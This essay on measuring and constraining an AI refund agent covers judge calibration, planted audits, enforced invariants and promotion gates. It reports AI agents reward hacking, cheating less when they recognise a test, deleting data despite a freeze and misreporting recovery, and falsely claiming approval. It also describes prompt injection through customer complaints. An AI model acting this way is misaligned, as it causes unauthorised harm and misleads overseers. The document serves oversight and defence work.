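In 1978, Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language models used as judges.

Suppose the judge flags 4.5% of the month's refund decisions, or 540, and has a sensitivity of 0.80. A difference of one percentage point in its specificity can then change the conclusion.

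| | Specificity 0.97 | Specificity 0.98 |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes caught | 187 | 308 |
| False alarms | 353 | 232 |
| Mistakes missed | 47 | 77 |
| Corrected error rate | 1.9% | 3.2% |
| 98% objective | Met | Missed |

A more accurate judge makes the agent look worse because both columns have the same 540 flags, and if fewer of them are false alarms, more must be real mistakes. Specificity matters this much because correct decisions vastly outnumber wrong ones. A one-point change in specificity changes the number of false alarms by about 118 a month, half the error budget, while a one-point change in sensitivity barely affects the result.

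The shop measures its judge's specificity by running it on decisions that people have already labelled. If the auditors found 12 mistakes in 600 decisions, the other 588 can be used for this. If the judge passes 97% of those, the 95% margin of error on its specificity is about 1.4 points either way, which puts the agent's corrected error rate anywhere from 0.1% to 3.7%. The auditors' labels alone would put the error rate at 2%, give or take 1.1 points, so the judge's estimate would be less certain even though it covers 12,000 decisions. Measuring specificity to within half a point would take about 4,500 correct decisions with human labels.

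With very few labels, the formula can produce impossible rates. The recommendation study estimated specificity for a set of film titles from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the result also becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero.

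A careful user accounts for uncertainty about the judge's accuracy in the final figure. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) measured a sensitivity of 61/70 and a specificity of 91/94 for a model that compared reviews of scientific papers. It then recalculated the corrected rate 10,000 times, each time drawing new values for both from the range that such small samples allow. The shop could do the same and report the resulting interval alongside its 1.9%.

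#### Calibration expires when the agent changes

The formula assumes that the judge has the same error rates on the current agent's work as on the work used to calibrate it. Li tested that assumption on 35 publicly released coding agents, using 250 software problems with automated tests. Three judges compared 20 pairs of agent versions. Correcting the judges' results with error rates measured on the older version raised the average error of the comparisons from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points. The judges also accepted failed work more often when it came from a more capable agent.

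Suppose the shop upgrades the language model behind its agent, and the true error rate stays at 1.9%. The new model phrases its decisions differently, which lowers the judge's specificity from 0.97 to 0.96. The judge now flags about 5.5% of decisions. Using the old specificity, the shop calculates an error rate of 3.2% and wrongly concludes that the upgrade made the agent worse.

Some teams guard against this by regularly running the judge on a fixed set of labelled examples. Li points out that this detects changes in the judge but can't detect new errors the judge makes on the new agent's output. The shop needs fresh human labels for the new version's decisions. Once it has them, the judge may save little work. In Li's coding comparisons, where the labels came from running software tests, adding the judge's verdicts to the labels for 80 problems narrowed the margin of error by only 5%.

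### How accurate judges are on agents' work

Some recent measurements of LLM judges look reassuring. In *HealthAdminBench* (2026), which tests agents on healthcare paperwork, a GPT-5.4 judge agreed with human reviewers on 93.3% of 60 subtasks, as often as the reviewers agreed with each other. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) compared 30 judges on 931 runs by agents operating phones. The best judge for each set of tasks was correct about 88% to 95% of the time. One common mistake was to fail an agent whose work, such as deleting an item from a database, left no trace on the screen. A judge of refunds therefore needs to see the ledger that records them.

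Accuracy is a poor summary when mistakes are rare, though. If an agent is right 98% of the time, a judge that never flags anything is 98% accurate. *CXBench* (2026), a benchmark for customer service in regulated industries, reports separate rates for faulty and sound runs. Measured against an expert's review of 120 runs, its judge caught 89% of those in which the agent broke the required process and passed 85% of the sound ones. If 240 of the refund agent's 12,000 decisions were wrong, a judge with those rates would flag about 1,960 decisions, and nearly nine in ten of the flags would be false alarms.

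Other results are weaker. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), judges that write out their verdicts assessed 292 expert-labelled runs by web agents. When they declared a success, they were right 77% to 89% of the time, but they recognised only 35% to 65% of real successes and were poor at spotting unintended side effects. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested whether judges could separate customer-service runs that had succeeded from runs in which the agent only reported success. Even with the full task specification, no judge scored above 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On another benchmark, judges took long series of operations as a sign that the work was done, even though the operations had changed nothing.

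A judge's inputs can matter more than its intelligence. *trajectory-judge* (2026) planted known faults in the runs of a simulated support desk. Some of these faults left the final reply unchanged, so a judge that saw only the customer's request and the reply had the same input for the faulty run and the clean one. It flagged between 34% and 76% of the runs with these faults, and it flagged clean runs just as often. The difference between the two flag rates equals sensitivity + specificity − 1, the denominator of the correction formula, and here it was zero. When the judge saw every step and was told to check each one, it separated the faulty runs from the clean ones perfectly.

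Even a judge that finds mistakes is useless if nothing records them. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) examined a judge attached to an agent that takes food and drink orders. In one batch of 100 test conversations, people confirmed 23 distinct defects, and the automatic quality gate flagged none. In a later set of 220 conversations, the judge had written notes about suspected bugs in 125. Its scoring form had categories only for intent, brand voice and personalisation, so 113 of its 114 notes about shopping carts and order confirmations ended up under "brand voice". The gate did not use the scores anyway, because it responded only to crashes and a few fixed checks. A flagged rate of zero contains no information about how many defects the gate missed, so no formula could have corrected the result.

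The shop's form should have a category for each way a refund can be wrong, and every flag should reach the person who maintains the score. Running the judge twice does not replace calibrating it. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) cites large evaluations in which judges were systematically biased even though they repeated their earlier verdicts more than 95% of the time.

### A low correction rate and an inattentive reviewer

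Clerks' corrections need the same scepticism. The correction rate combines two unknowns:

correction rate = agent's error rate × share of its errors that the clerks catch

Suppose the clerks corrected 60 of the month's 12,000 drafts, or 0.5%. If they caught every mistake, the agent was right 99.5% of the time. If the agent was wrong as often as in the baseline period, it made about 204 mistakes and the clerks missed about 144 of them.

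Psychologists call the second possibility automation complacency. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments and found that people monitor an automated system less well when other tasks compete for their attention. This was true of experts as well as novices, and simple practice didn't prevent it. The problem is worse when errors are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when one image in a hundred did. A clerk looking for seven bad drafts among 400 is much closer to the second condition.

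Careful reviewers also miss defects when they have no draft to approve. Zhang and colleagues had two people independently label 80 of the ordering agent's conversations. One found defects in 15 and the other in 9. They disagreed on eight conversations, seven of which contained a real defect that one of them had overlooked.

Airport security addresses this with software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real luggage and records whether the screener notices. The shop can do the same by adding 100 refund drafts that it knows to be wrong to the clerks' queue over the month, three or four a day. If the clerks correct 30 of them, they catch about 30% of errors, so their 60 corrections of real drafts imply about 200 real mistakes, or 1.7% of decisions. This calculation uses the earlier correction formula, with a sensitivity of 0.30 and a specificity of 1.

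With only 100 planted errors, the clerks' true catch rate could be anywhere from about 21% to 39%, which implies between 154 and 286 real mistakes. The shop can tell that the 0.5% figure is wrong, but not whether the agent is within its budget. The planted drafts should copy mistakes that auditors have found in real decisions, since clerks will catch crude ones more easily. The payment system also has to cancel any planted draft that a clerk approves, so that no money moves. Telling the clerks that the queue contains planted errors, without saying which drafts they are, gives them a reason to keep reading.

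### Agents that satisfy the measure without doing the task

The mistakes discussed so far have been accidental, but an agent may also find a way to score well without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a refund agent that is scored on how few of its decisions customers reopen could tell every customer that its decision is final.

How often agents cheat depends heavily on the model. In December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker of its own safety tests. Its reward-hacking benchmark lists the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports the highest rates, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8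 Flash. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%, so the developer is a poor guide to how often a model cheats. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store of files deleted 9,100 megabytes that another team was still using, and didn't report it.

The ranking is more useful for ruling models out than for choosing among the best. Each variant ran only five times, and Claude Opus 5.5's score of 4.1% has an interval of 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself but sells private ones to AI developers. The figures can't be used to predict how often a model would cheat on refunds, because the tasks are different.

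Telling models not to cheat reduces cheating but doesn't end it. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity challenges. The models passed 41.5% on average, but only 26.1% without cheating. Cheating included searching the web for published solutions. The strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure, cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. Four models cheated more after receiving anti-cheating instructions.

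Hidden checks can catch some of this automatically. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds shortcuts into computing tasks so that software can detect when an agent takes one. The shop could similarly create test orders whose delivery date is missing from every record. The policy requires the agent to pass such cases to a person. An agent that instead refuses the refund because "the return window has closed" must have made up the date.

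Such checks catch only the shortcuts that someone thought of, and an agent may recognise the test. The LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a scenario with a planted shortcut in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs. Adding a line that said the environment was a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced that to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line reduced cheating only from 57% to 53%. The post calls its results very tentative, but they are a good reason to make test orders look like real ones and not to treat a clean result as proof that the agent takes no shortcuts.

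Random audits avoid the problem of recognition because auditors choose from real requests after the agent has acted. They can also reveal a trick nobody predicted, provided the auditors check more than the final amount. In *CXBench*, GLM-5.1 reached the right outcome in 77.5% of runs, but it both reached the right outcome and followed the required process in only 21.7% of runs. A refund agent that skips the order lookup and happens to pay the right sum has met the shop's objective on that request, but it will eventually pay a wrong one if it keeps skipping the lookup. Auditors should record the skipped lookup as a warning, separately from the outcome.

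Audits cannot find every case. If the agent gamed ten of the month's 12,000 decisions, 600 random audits would miss all ten about 60% of the time. The shop can tolerate that when each gamed decision costs it at most $50. Auditing more decisions would also reveal a change in the agent's behaviour sooner.

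## Choosing the invariants and enforcing them

The $50 limit makes a few gamed decisions tolerable only if it holds for every payment, including those the agent makes because it misread the policy or a customer tricked it. The shop therefore needs to choose its invariants carefully and enforce each one where the agent can't bypass it.

### Which limits should be invariants

A limit is a good candidate for an invariant if it passes three tests:

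- Crossing it would cause severe harm, or harm that nobody can undo.
- A program can check the condition before the action takes effect.
- The check doesn't depend on the agent's judgement or on anything the agent wrote.

| Candidate rule | Severe or irreversible? | Checkable beforehand? | Independent of the agent? | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay only the account the customer paid from | Yes, money sent to a stranger rarely comes back | Yes | Yes | Invariant |
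| Pay at most $5,000 a day | Yes, because errors can repeat | Yes, from a running total | Yes | Invariant |
| Accept a damage claim only if the goods arrived damaged | No, at most $50 | No, someone has to weigh the evidence | No | Objective |
| Have no more than 1% of decisions reopened | No | No, customers reopen cases later | Yes | Counter-measure |
| Never show one customer's details to another | Yes | Partly, by searching replies for other customers' names and addresses | Yes | Invariant for what a program can find, audits for the rest |

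A single duplicate refund of $30 would hardly hurt the shop, but the severity test has to allow for repetition, because a fault that refunds one order twice will probably refund hundreds twice before anyone notices. The $50 limit is needed because the shop measured the agent's 98.3% on refunds up to that amount and has no evidence that the agent can handle larger ones alone.

A soft constraint, as *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* uses the term, cannot replace an invariant where the harm is permanent. It relies on a fixed sequence of corrective actions to repair a violation, and no such sequence reliably recovers a payment sent to a stranger's account.

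A refund rule that requires proof of delivery fails the independence test if the program reads the proof from a field the agent fills in. The shop should also review its invariants as a set. On its own, the $50 limit would let the agent split a $90 refund into two payments of $45. The rule against a second payment for the same order prevents this.

### Kagai's five categories

*Governance Models for Agentic Software Delivery* (Kagai, 2026), a concept paper without data, sorts invariants into five categories. Its running example is an agent that releases a new version of a payment service during a busy sale.

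| Category | Kagai's example | Refund agent's equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Security | No release with a known critical vulnerability | Pays only the original account |
| Cost | A cap on computing resources | Pays at most $5,000 a day, and never twice for one order |
| Reliability | Transaction success above 99.5% | None |
| Compliance | Separation of duties, and records for auditors | None |
| Blast radius (how much one mistake can affect) | No more than 5% of traffic on the new version without human review | Pays nothing above $50 without approval |

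The list helps find gaps. For instance, the shop has no compliance rule and might want one that blocks any payment without a stored record of the decision.

Kagai's reliability threshold is an objective, not an invariant, because it allows some failures. If the payment service handles 2,000 transactions a minute, a success rate of 99.5% allows ten failures every minute. No single transaction breaks the threshold, so a program can't use it to decide whether to refuse a particular transaction. In Kagai's example, the monitoring component pauses the release and alerts people after the rate has fallen.

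Kagai writes that service-level objectives "map naturally to runtime invariants". If the two were treated as the same, however, a brief dip caused by a bank's outage would count as a breach, and staff who saw breaches every week would stop treating them as emergencies.

The same threshold can be used in a true invariant if it is a condition on an action. For example, a rule could forbid the agent from sending more traffic to the new version while the success rate over the last five minutes is below 99.5%, and a program can check this before each step. Similarly, the shop could block unapproved payments once the error budget is used up. That block would be an invariant, while the 98% target would remain an objective.

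### Why a 100% objective is not enough

If each invariant were written as an objective of 100%, the error budget would be (1 − 1) × 12,000 = 0, and calculating the burn rate would require dividing by zero. The shop would get no early warning, because the first failure would already exceed the budget.

Measurement doesn't help either. If one payment in the month broke a rule, the shop's random audits would have only a 5% chance of including it, and even if they did, the money would already be gone.

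A large penalty in the agent's score has a similar weakness. In *SARC*, a framework for enforcing rules on agents as they run, Besanson (2026) argues that a finite penalty doesn't generally replace a hard constraint. Suppose an agent earns one point per satisfied customer and loses 50 points for paying the wrong account. If one forbidden payment would let it satisfy 60 more customers, making that payment raises its score. If the penalty were 100 points, the payment would still raise its score whenever it let the agent satisfy more than 100 additional customers.

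Some frameworks accept a small probability of failure. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) describes behavioural contracts that an agent satisfies with at least a stated probability, as well as rules that a checker enforces when the model's output becomes an action. Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, a survey of agents that run networks and IT systems, propose a probabilistic clause for any action that changes a system:

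Pr(the action violates policy or an invariant) ≤ ε

The operator has to choose ε for each deployment and estimate this probability over a declared range of incidents, using an independent way of detecting violations. If the shop set ε at 0.1%, it would accept up to 12 violations on average in 12,000 decisions. The clause is therefore a safety objective, useful where no exact check exists.

Bilal and colleagues keep exact checks as separate conditions. In their example for network changes, a change goes ahead only if it passes the policy check, passes the invariant check and has a risk score below a threshold:

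risk = α × reach + β × novelty + γ × (1 − test coverage)

Reach is the change's potential impact, novelty is its distance from changes known to be safe, and α, β and γ are weights. A change that breaks an invariant is unacceptable even if its score is low. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) applies the same principle to high-risk agents generally, so good results on soft measures can't make up for a hard check that failed or whose result is unknown. Both works propose these rules as designs without testing them on a running agent.

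An enforced limit can fail too, because the program that checks it may have bugs. Besanson simulated a purchasing task 50 times and found no violations of hard constraints when the checks were exact. When Besanson introduced errors into the checks and the enforcement, violations appeared to depend on how often the checks and enforcement failed rather than on how many chances the agent had to break a rule. The simulation can't show how often real checks are wrong, but it suggests that an invariant is about as reliable as the program enforcing it, even if the agent gets worse.

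### An instruction is not an invariant: the Replit deletion

In July 2025 a coding agent from Replit, a platform for building software by describing it in ordinary language, deleted a live database belonging to SaaStr, a community for software companies. SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, was trying out the agent. Fortune (2025) reports that the deletion happened during a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent any change to live systems. SaaStr says that it lost 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles, and that the agent received eleven warnings in capital letters.

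The freeze existed only as text in the conversation. The agent had direct access to the live database, and SaaStr concluded that Replit's architecture could not enforce a freeze. None of the eleven warnings changed which commands the database would accept, so a twelfth would not have helped. The agent also told Lemkin that the data could not be restored, but he recovered it.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion "should never be possible" and announced that the company would separate development databases from live ones. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the live database and reads it through a read-only copy. This restriction is an invariant because it holds regardless of how the agent interprets its instructions.

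The agent can still delete live data in one way. If it deletes a column from the development database and the user then publishes the application, the live database loses that column too. Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for the user's approval, so the protection depends on the user reading the warning.

Podala Narasimha (2026), in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, states the general principle that "the model is not a security boundary" and advises designers to assume that an attacker controls the agent completely. An attacker can gain control through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text that the agent reads, such as a line in a customer's complaint telling it to send $500 to another account. If the shop's four invariants hold, the attacker can at worst make the agent issue one refund per order, of up to $50, to the account that paid for the order,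 with total refunds of no more than $5,000 a day.

### Enforcement, step by step

An enforcement point is a component outside the agent that checks each action and can refuse it before it takes effect. The shop's is a short program between the agent and the payment processor. It handles each refund in six steps:

1. The agent submits a typed request, a form with fixed fields for the order number and the amount in cents.
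2. The enforcement point puts the request into a standard form and rejects it if a field is missing or invalid.
3. It looks up the order, any earlier refund and the day's total in the shop's own records.
4. It checks the request against the four invariants.
5. It permits the payment, refuses it or escalates it to a clerk.
6. After a permitted payment, a separate program confirms in the processor's ledger that the right amount reached the right account.

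The form has no field for the destination account. The enforcement point takes the account from the order record, so the agent cannot request a payment to someone else. This is safer than letting the agent name an account and then checking it.

Ordinary access permissions are usually too coarse for the invariant check. Podala Narasimha gives an example from Kubernetes, software that runs programs across many computers. Its permissions can let an agent change how many copies of a program are running, but they can't stop it from choosing zero, which shuts the program down. Preventing that requires a rule about the content of the request. Similarly, permission to issue refunds doesn't distinguish a $5 refund from a $5,000 one.

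The enforcement point is useless if the agent can bypass it. In Podala Narasimha's design, the agent has no network connection to the system it manages, and only the tools behind the enforcement point hold the credentials. The refund agent shouldn't have the password for the payment processor either.

*Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes an enforcement system that issues a signed permit for each approved action. The permit matches one exact request, so an agent can't get approval to spend $30 and then spend $300. If a check can't finish, for instance because a database is down, the system denies the action or holds it for review. The shop should likewise hold an escalated refund until a clerk answers, however long that takes.

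Fatmi tested the system on a single computer. The median decision took 2.2 milliseconds, and 95% took less than 9.6. None of 10,000 attempts to call a tool directly succeeded. But coverage, which Fatmi calculates as 1 minus the share of attempts that ran without a valid permit, was only 0.9993 even when nobody deliberately tried to bypass the system. Taken literally, that means about seven attempts in 10,000 ran without a valid permit. Fatmi attributes the gap to deliberately injected faults and malformed requests, but a team that found such a gap in its own system should investigate every case.

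The ledger check is necessary because a permit records only what the enforcement point allowed. Bilal and colleagues list four reasons why an approved action can still do harm, and each could affect a refund:

| Reason | Example for a refund |
|---|---|
| The check's model of the system omits something | The customer's bank has already reversed the charge |
| The evidence is out of date | The order record doesn't yet show an earlier refund |
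| The checker has a defect | The program reads euros as dollars |
| The action doesn't happen as planned | The processor pays, times out and then pays again |

A breach is a payment that broke an invariant, as shown in the ledger, and a blocked attempt is one that the enforcement point stopped in time. The shop counts the two separately because the limit worked in a blocked attempt but failed in a breach.

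An invariant must also hold while a change is in progress. During a network update, for example, the old and new settings can both be safe while a mixture of the two sends traffic in a loop. Similarly, suppose a clerk corrects a $20 refund that should have been $30. If the system pays the $30 before cancelling the $20, the order temporarily has two refunds, and it keeps both if the cancellation fails. The system can avoid this by cancelling the $20 refund first.

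### Limits on totals need shared state

Three of the shop's invariants concern a single payment or order, but the $5,000 limit depends on everything the agent has paid that day. The monitor in *Agent Contracts* adds up what an agent has consumed after each action and halts it when the total exceeds the limit. If the refund agent had paid $4,990 and then paid another $50, such a monitor would halt it only after the total had reached $5,040. Checking afterwards may be unavoidable when nobody knows the amount in advance, such as how much computing a model will use to write an answer. A refund's amount is known beforehand, so the enforcement point can add it to the total before deciding whether to allow the payment.

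Even that isn't enough if several copies of the agent work at once. Suppose the day's total is $4,960 when two refunds arrive together.

| Step | Refund A: $30 | Refund B: $35 | Day's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the total | $4,960 | $4,960 | $4,960 |
| Add the refund and check | $4,990, within the limit | $4,995, within the limit | $4,960 |
| Pay | Paid | Paid | $5,025 |

Each check was correct for the figure it used, but the two payments together exceeded the limit by $25. The excess grows with more copies. If twenty copies each read a total of $4,950 and each paid $50, the total would reach $5,950.

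Programmers call this a race condition. The remedy is to keep a single shared total and make reading, checking and adding to it one indivisible operation. The system then reserves refund A's $30, raising the total to $4,990, before it reads the total for refund B. Refund B would bring the total to $5,025, so the system sends it to a clerk.

The enforcement point has to reserve the money before the payment and release the reservation only if the payment certainly failed. A timeout isn't proof of failure, because the processor may have paid and lost the connection before replying. The money should count as spent until the ledger shows whether the payment went through.

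A business with servers in two regions might find a shared total too slow. It could give each region its own limit of $2,500, but one region might then run out while the other still had money left. Giving each region the full $5,000 would double the real limit to $10,000.

Fatmi's tests included a million copies of one request, sent through 64 parallel processes, and the action never ran twice. This is good evidence that the method prevents accidental repetition, but it doesn't solve this problem, because refunds A and B are different requests drawing on one total. Blocking repeated requests would not fully enforce the shop's rule against second payments either, because two refunds of $30 and $32 for the same order are also different requests. The enforcement point therefore has to look for an earlier payment by order number. Bilal and colleagues propose a step-by-step procedure but leave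 the implementer to define how it handles parallel requests and retries.

### A trial of typed action contracts

In *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI*, Sohail and Haider tested enforced limits on an agent in a working client-management application. Each action had a typed contract that defined its inputs, who could use it, and how the application would validate and execute it. Some workflows also waited for the user's confirmation. The agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model they chose partly to show that safety didn't depend on a strong model.

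They wrote 25 tasks, most of them designed to provoke a particular failure, such as an incomplete request or an ambiguous name. The agent attempted each task once with the limits in place and once with permission filtering, validation and confirmation switched off. The application's own back-end checks stayed on both times.

| | With the limits | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
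| Unsafe changes | 0 | 2 |
| Ambiguous requests that led to a clarifying question | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Tasks that needed further human action | 8 of 25 | 0 of 25 |
| Average time for a routine action | About 6.0 seconds | About 4.5 seconds |

Both unsafe changes affected the wrong client. In one task, the user asked the agent to update John's phone number, but the database held three clients named John. The user had permission and the request was valid, so it passed the application's own checks. With the limits in place, the system found the three matches and asked which one the user meant.

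The higher completion rate is more surprising, since one would expect limits to lower it. Sohail and Haider attribute it partly to better error messages. When a user asked for a new client without giving contact details, the constrained system listed the missing email address and phone number, and the agent asked for them. Without the limits, the application returned a general failure message, and the agent guessed values until its third attempt succeeded.

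The numbers are small. If the limits made no difference and the results were independent, a gap of six or more tasks in either direction would appear about 7% of the time, and the two unsafe changes would fall in the same condition about half the time. All three multi-step tasks failed without the limits, and seven of the eight failures came from those tasks and the four ambiguous ones. Sohail and Haider attribute the multi-step failures to the missing review, but a fault in the switch that skipped the confirmation step could have had the same effect.

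The design of the limits is better evidence than the totals. If a user lacks permission for an action, the system removes it from the model's list of choices, so a worse model couldn't choose it either. The question about ambiguous names depends partly on what the model submits, and it failed in one of four cases. The trial covered one application and mostly awkward requests, so it can't show how often either problem occurs in ordinary work.

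### What a model checker can prove

Testing covers only the cases someone tries, while a model checker covers every case in a simplified description of the system. The description consists of possible states and the steps between them. The checker starts from the initial state, follows every possible step until it finds no new states, and checks whether the invariant holds in each state it reaches.

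*Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (Soni, 2026) applies this method to Antahkarana, Soni's own software for running agents. One model covers the agent's actions, budgets and obligations, and another covers its memory. Each has 273 reachable states. A third model, with 291 reachable states, covers the central safety rule that no action takes effect without a valid permit issued for it. The invariants held in every reachable state of all three models.

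A checker with a bug might approve everything, so Soni also tested it on deliberately broken models. One let an action skip the permit, and the checker found a four-step route to the violation. Another let an action reuse a permit, and the checker found a five-step route. It also rejected all five broken versions of the agent model and all four of the memory model. The shop can similarly test its live system by regularly submitting a test request for $51 and confirming that the enforcement point won't pay it without approval.

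Soni then released six more versions of the software, and the number of acceptance tests grew from 122 to 563. The original safety invariants passed every time without modification. This is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that they will pass in the next release.

A proof about a model also leaves several things open about the running system:

- The model is small. The shop's daily total alone can take 5,001 values in whole dollars, so a model with a few hundred states has to replace amounts with something cruder, such as "below the limit" and "at the limit". An error in the addition could disappear in that simplification.
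- The program may differ from the model. Soni compares them by replaying records of actions through the model. It accepted a million artificial records of legal behaviour and rejected one with a bypass, but neither result proves that the program can only do what the model does.
- The model leaves out the learned parts. In Antahkarana, a scoring function estimates how risky an action is, and the proof says nothing about whether its estimates are right.
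- The outside world may not behave as the model assumes. A proof that the enforcement point permits one payment per order doesn't stop the processor from paying it twice.

All the results come from Soni's own tests. Soni has published the software so that others can repeat them.

Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, require the agent to supply a machine-checkable proof before an operation can run. The proof must show that the operation keeps the agreed constraints in every case its model allows. They prove that the constraints then hold throughout execution, even if the agent is hostile. This guarantee still depends on the model being right, so they treat the conditions under which it implies safety in the world as a separate question.

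### Objections

A rule covers only what its author thought of. Besanson concedes that if a check misses a class of harmful actions, the system is "auditable against the wrong specification". The problem is worst when the rules list what an agent may not do, since everything else is allowed. The shop's form instead offers a single action, a refund on an existing order, so the agent can't issue a gift card or change a price, even though nobody wrote a rule against either.

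The permitted action can still cause unforeseen harm. If fraudsters discover that the agent accepts any claim that mentions a broken zip, their refunds will pass all four checks, and the shop will have to rely on its audits to discover the fraud.

Other harms are easy to foresee but hard to express as a condition. No short program can reliably tell whether a reply is insulting or whether the agent treats similar customers differently. Fatmi excludes judgements about intent from Faramesh because they would prevent it from always giving the same verdict on the same request.

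When no rule can detect an error directly, a rough substitute sometimes works. Sohail and Haider's system couldn't recognise the wrong John, but it could count the matching clients and stop when there was more than one. The shop could do the same when a customer has several recent orders. If no substitute exists and the harm is mild, an objective and regular audits are enough. If the harm is severe, a missed objective would reveal the problem too late, so a person should keep approving that type of action however well the agent scores. For example, a person should approve any refund where the customer claims a faulty heater injured a child, even if the refund is only $40.

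Strict rules also block some legitimate actions. A customer who returns two items from one order a week apart may deserve two refunds, but the shop's invariant stops the agent from paying the second. The agent should therefore have a way to proceed after a refusal. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) describes a system that can block an action, redirect it to a safe alternative or escalate it to a person. The system then shows the agent which rule applied and, where possible, what to do next.

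The shop can send the second refund to a clerk at the usual cost of $1.50. It can also send requests to clerks on the day after a sale, when legitimate refunds might reach $5,000 by mid-afternoon. Handling 100 remaining requests would take five hours of clerks' time and cost $150, a reasonable price for capping losses.

A badly written rule causes bigger problems. In Sohail and Haider's trial, one contract lacked default values for two fields and caused five validation failures in a row before they corrected it. The shop should therefore record how often clerks approve actions that the enforcement point stopped. If they approve nearly all second refunds on the same order, the shop could allow several payments per order as long as the total never exceeds what the customer paid. This would again let the agent split a $90 refund into two $45 payments, so the $50 limit would have to apply to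 the total refunded on each order rather than to each payment.

A person has to decide whether to loosen an agent's limits, because limits the agent could loosen itself would not constrain it. Soni's software can tighten its own rules automatically but needs a person's approval to relax them. That is a sensible default, but if nobody reviews the rules, they can only become stricter, and the agent will pass more and more of its work back to the clerks.

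## Deciding whether the evidence is enough to widen autonomy

The shop wants to let its agent pay refunds of up to $50 without a clerk. A promotion gate is the conditions that must hold before an organisation raises an agent's autonomy level. The shop should write these conditions down before the trial starts, because a team that has waited a month for results will be inclined to accept them, good or bad.

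### The shop's gate

The gate for this action class has four conditions:

1. Random audits show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 2% of the agent's decisions are wrong.
2. The payment processor's ledger shows no breach during the trial, and the enforcement point stopped every test request that broke a limit.
3. Staff have practised restoring the approval requirement on the live system and timed how long it takes.
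4. The head of customer service has authorised the change, by name, for this action class and this version of the agent.

If any condition fails, clerks keep approving every payment, however good the other results are. An agent can do well on the first condition and badly on the second. EconoTimes' *ShellBench Finds AI Agents Passed Tasks While Breaking Safety Rules* (2026) reports on a benchmark that tested 12 models on 100 everyday workplace tasks, for a total of 53,100 runs. The agent met the correctness requirements in 26,151 runs, but 2,589 of those, about 10%, included a safety failure.

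The third condition concerns how quickly the switch works, because the shop can rarely recover a refund after paying it. At 400 requests a day, a switch that takes an hour to work lets about 17 more decisions through. The exercise should also cover payments in progress when someone uses the switch.

A person has to sign because the audit results don't cover everything that affects the decision, such as a sale next week or a refund policy that is about to change. The shop should record the signature somewhere the agent can't write to. In some of the real coding sessions Zhang studied, agents falsely claimed to have approval from a reviewing agent, or merged code into the main version without authorisation.

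*Earned Autonomy*, a standard from NeuBird, whose agent diagnoses and repairs faults in live computer systems, has a similar gate. The agent must identify the root cause correctly more than 94% of the time, the area its mistakes can affect must be bounded, and a change must be reversed automatically if the system's health gets worse. NeuBird doesn't give the number of cases behind the 94%. An agent that was right in 95 of 100 cases would appear to pass, but its true accuracy could be as low as 89.8% at 95% confidence.

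### How many decisions to audit

If an agent's true error rate is e, the chance that n randomly chosen decisions are all correct is (1 − e)ⁿ. The shop wants a sample large enough that an agent at the limit would produce a perfect record no more than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − e)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for n gives:

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − e)

| Accuracy to show | Audits needed if none finds an error | Time at 20 audits a day | Cost at $7 each |
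|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 149 | 8 days | $1,043 |
| 99% | 299 | 15 days | $2,093 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 150 days | $20,965 |

Each error found raises the number of audits needed. For a 98% target, the shop needs 236 audits with one error, 313 with two, 386 with three, 456 with four and 523 with five.

Suppose the auditors check 500 refund decisions and find five errors. The agent's observed accuracy is 99%, comfortably better than the objective. But an agent that was wrong 2% of the time would make five or fewer errors in about 6.5% of such samples, which is more than the 5% the gate allows. The upper bound on the error rate is about 2.1%, so the agent does not pass, though it would have with four errors.

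Many agents that meet the objective will also fail this gate. The refund agent was right 98.3% of the time in the baseline period. If that is its true accuracy, it has only about a 7% chance of passing on 500 audits. Raising the chance to 80% would take roughly 13,000 audits. That is more decisions than the agent makes in a month, and auditing them would cost about $90,000. An agent that is right 99% of the time needs about 1,000 audits for the same 80% chance, and one that is right 99.5% of the time needs fewer than 400. When an agent's accuracy is just above the objective, fixing its most common mistakes is usually cheaper than proving that it meets the objective.

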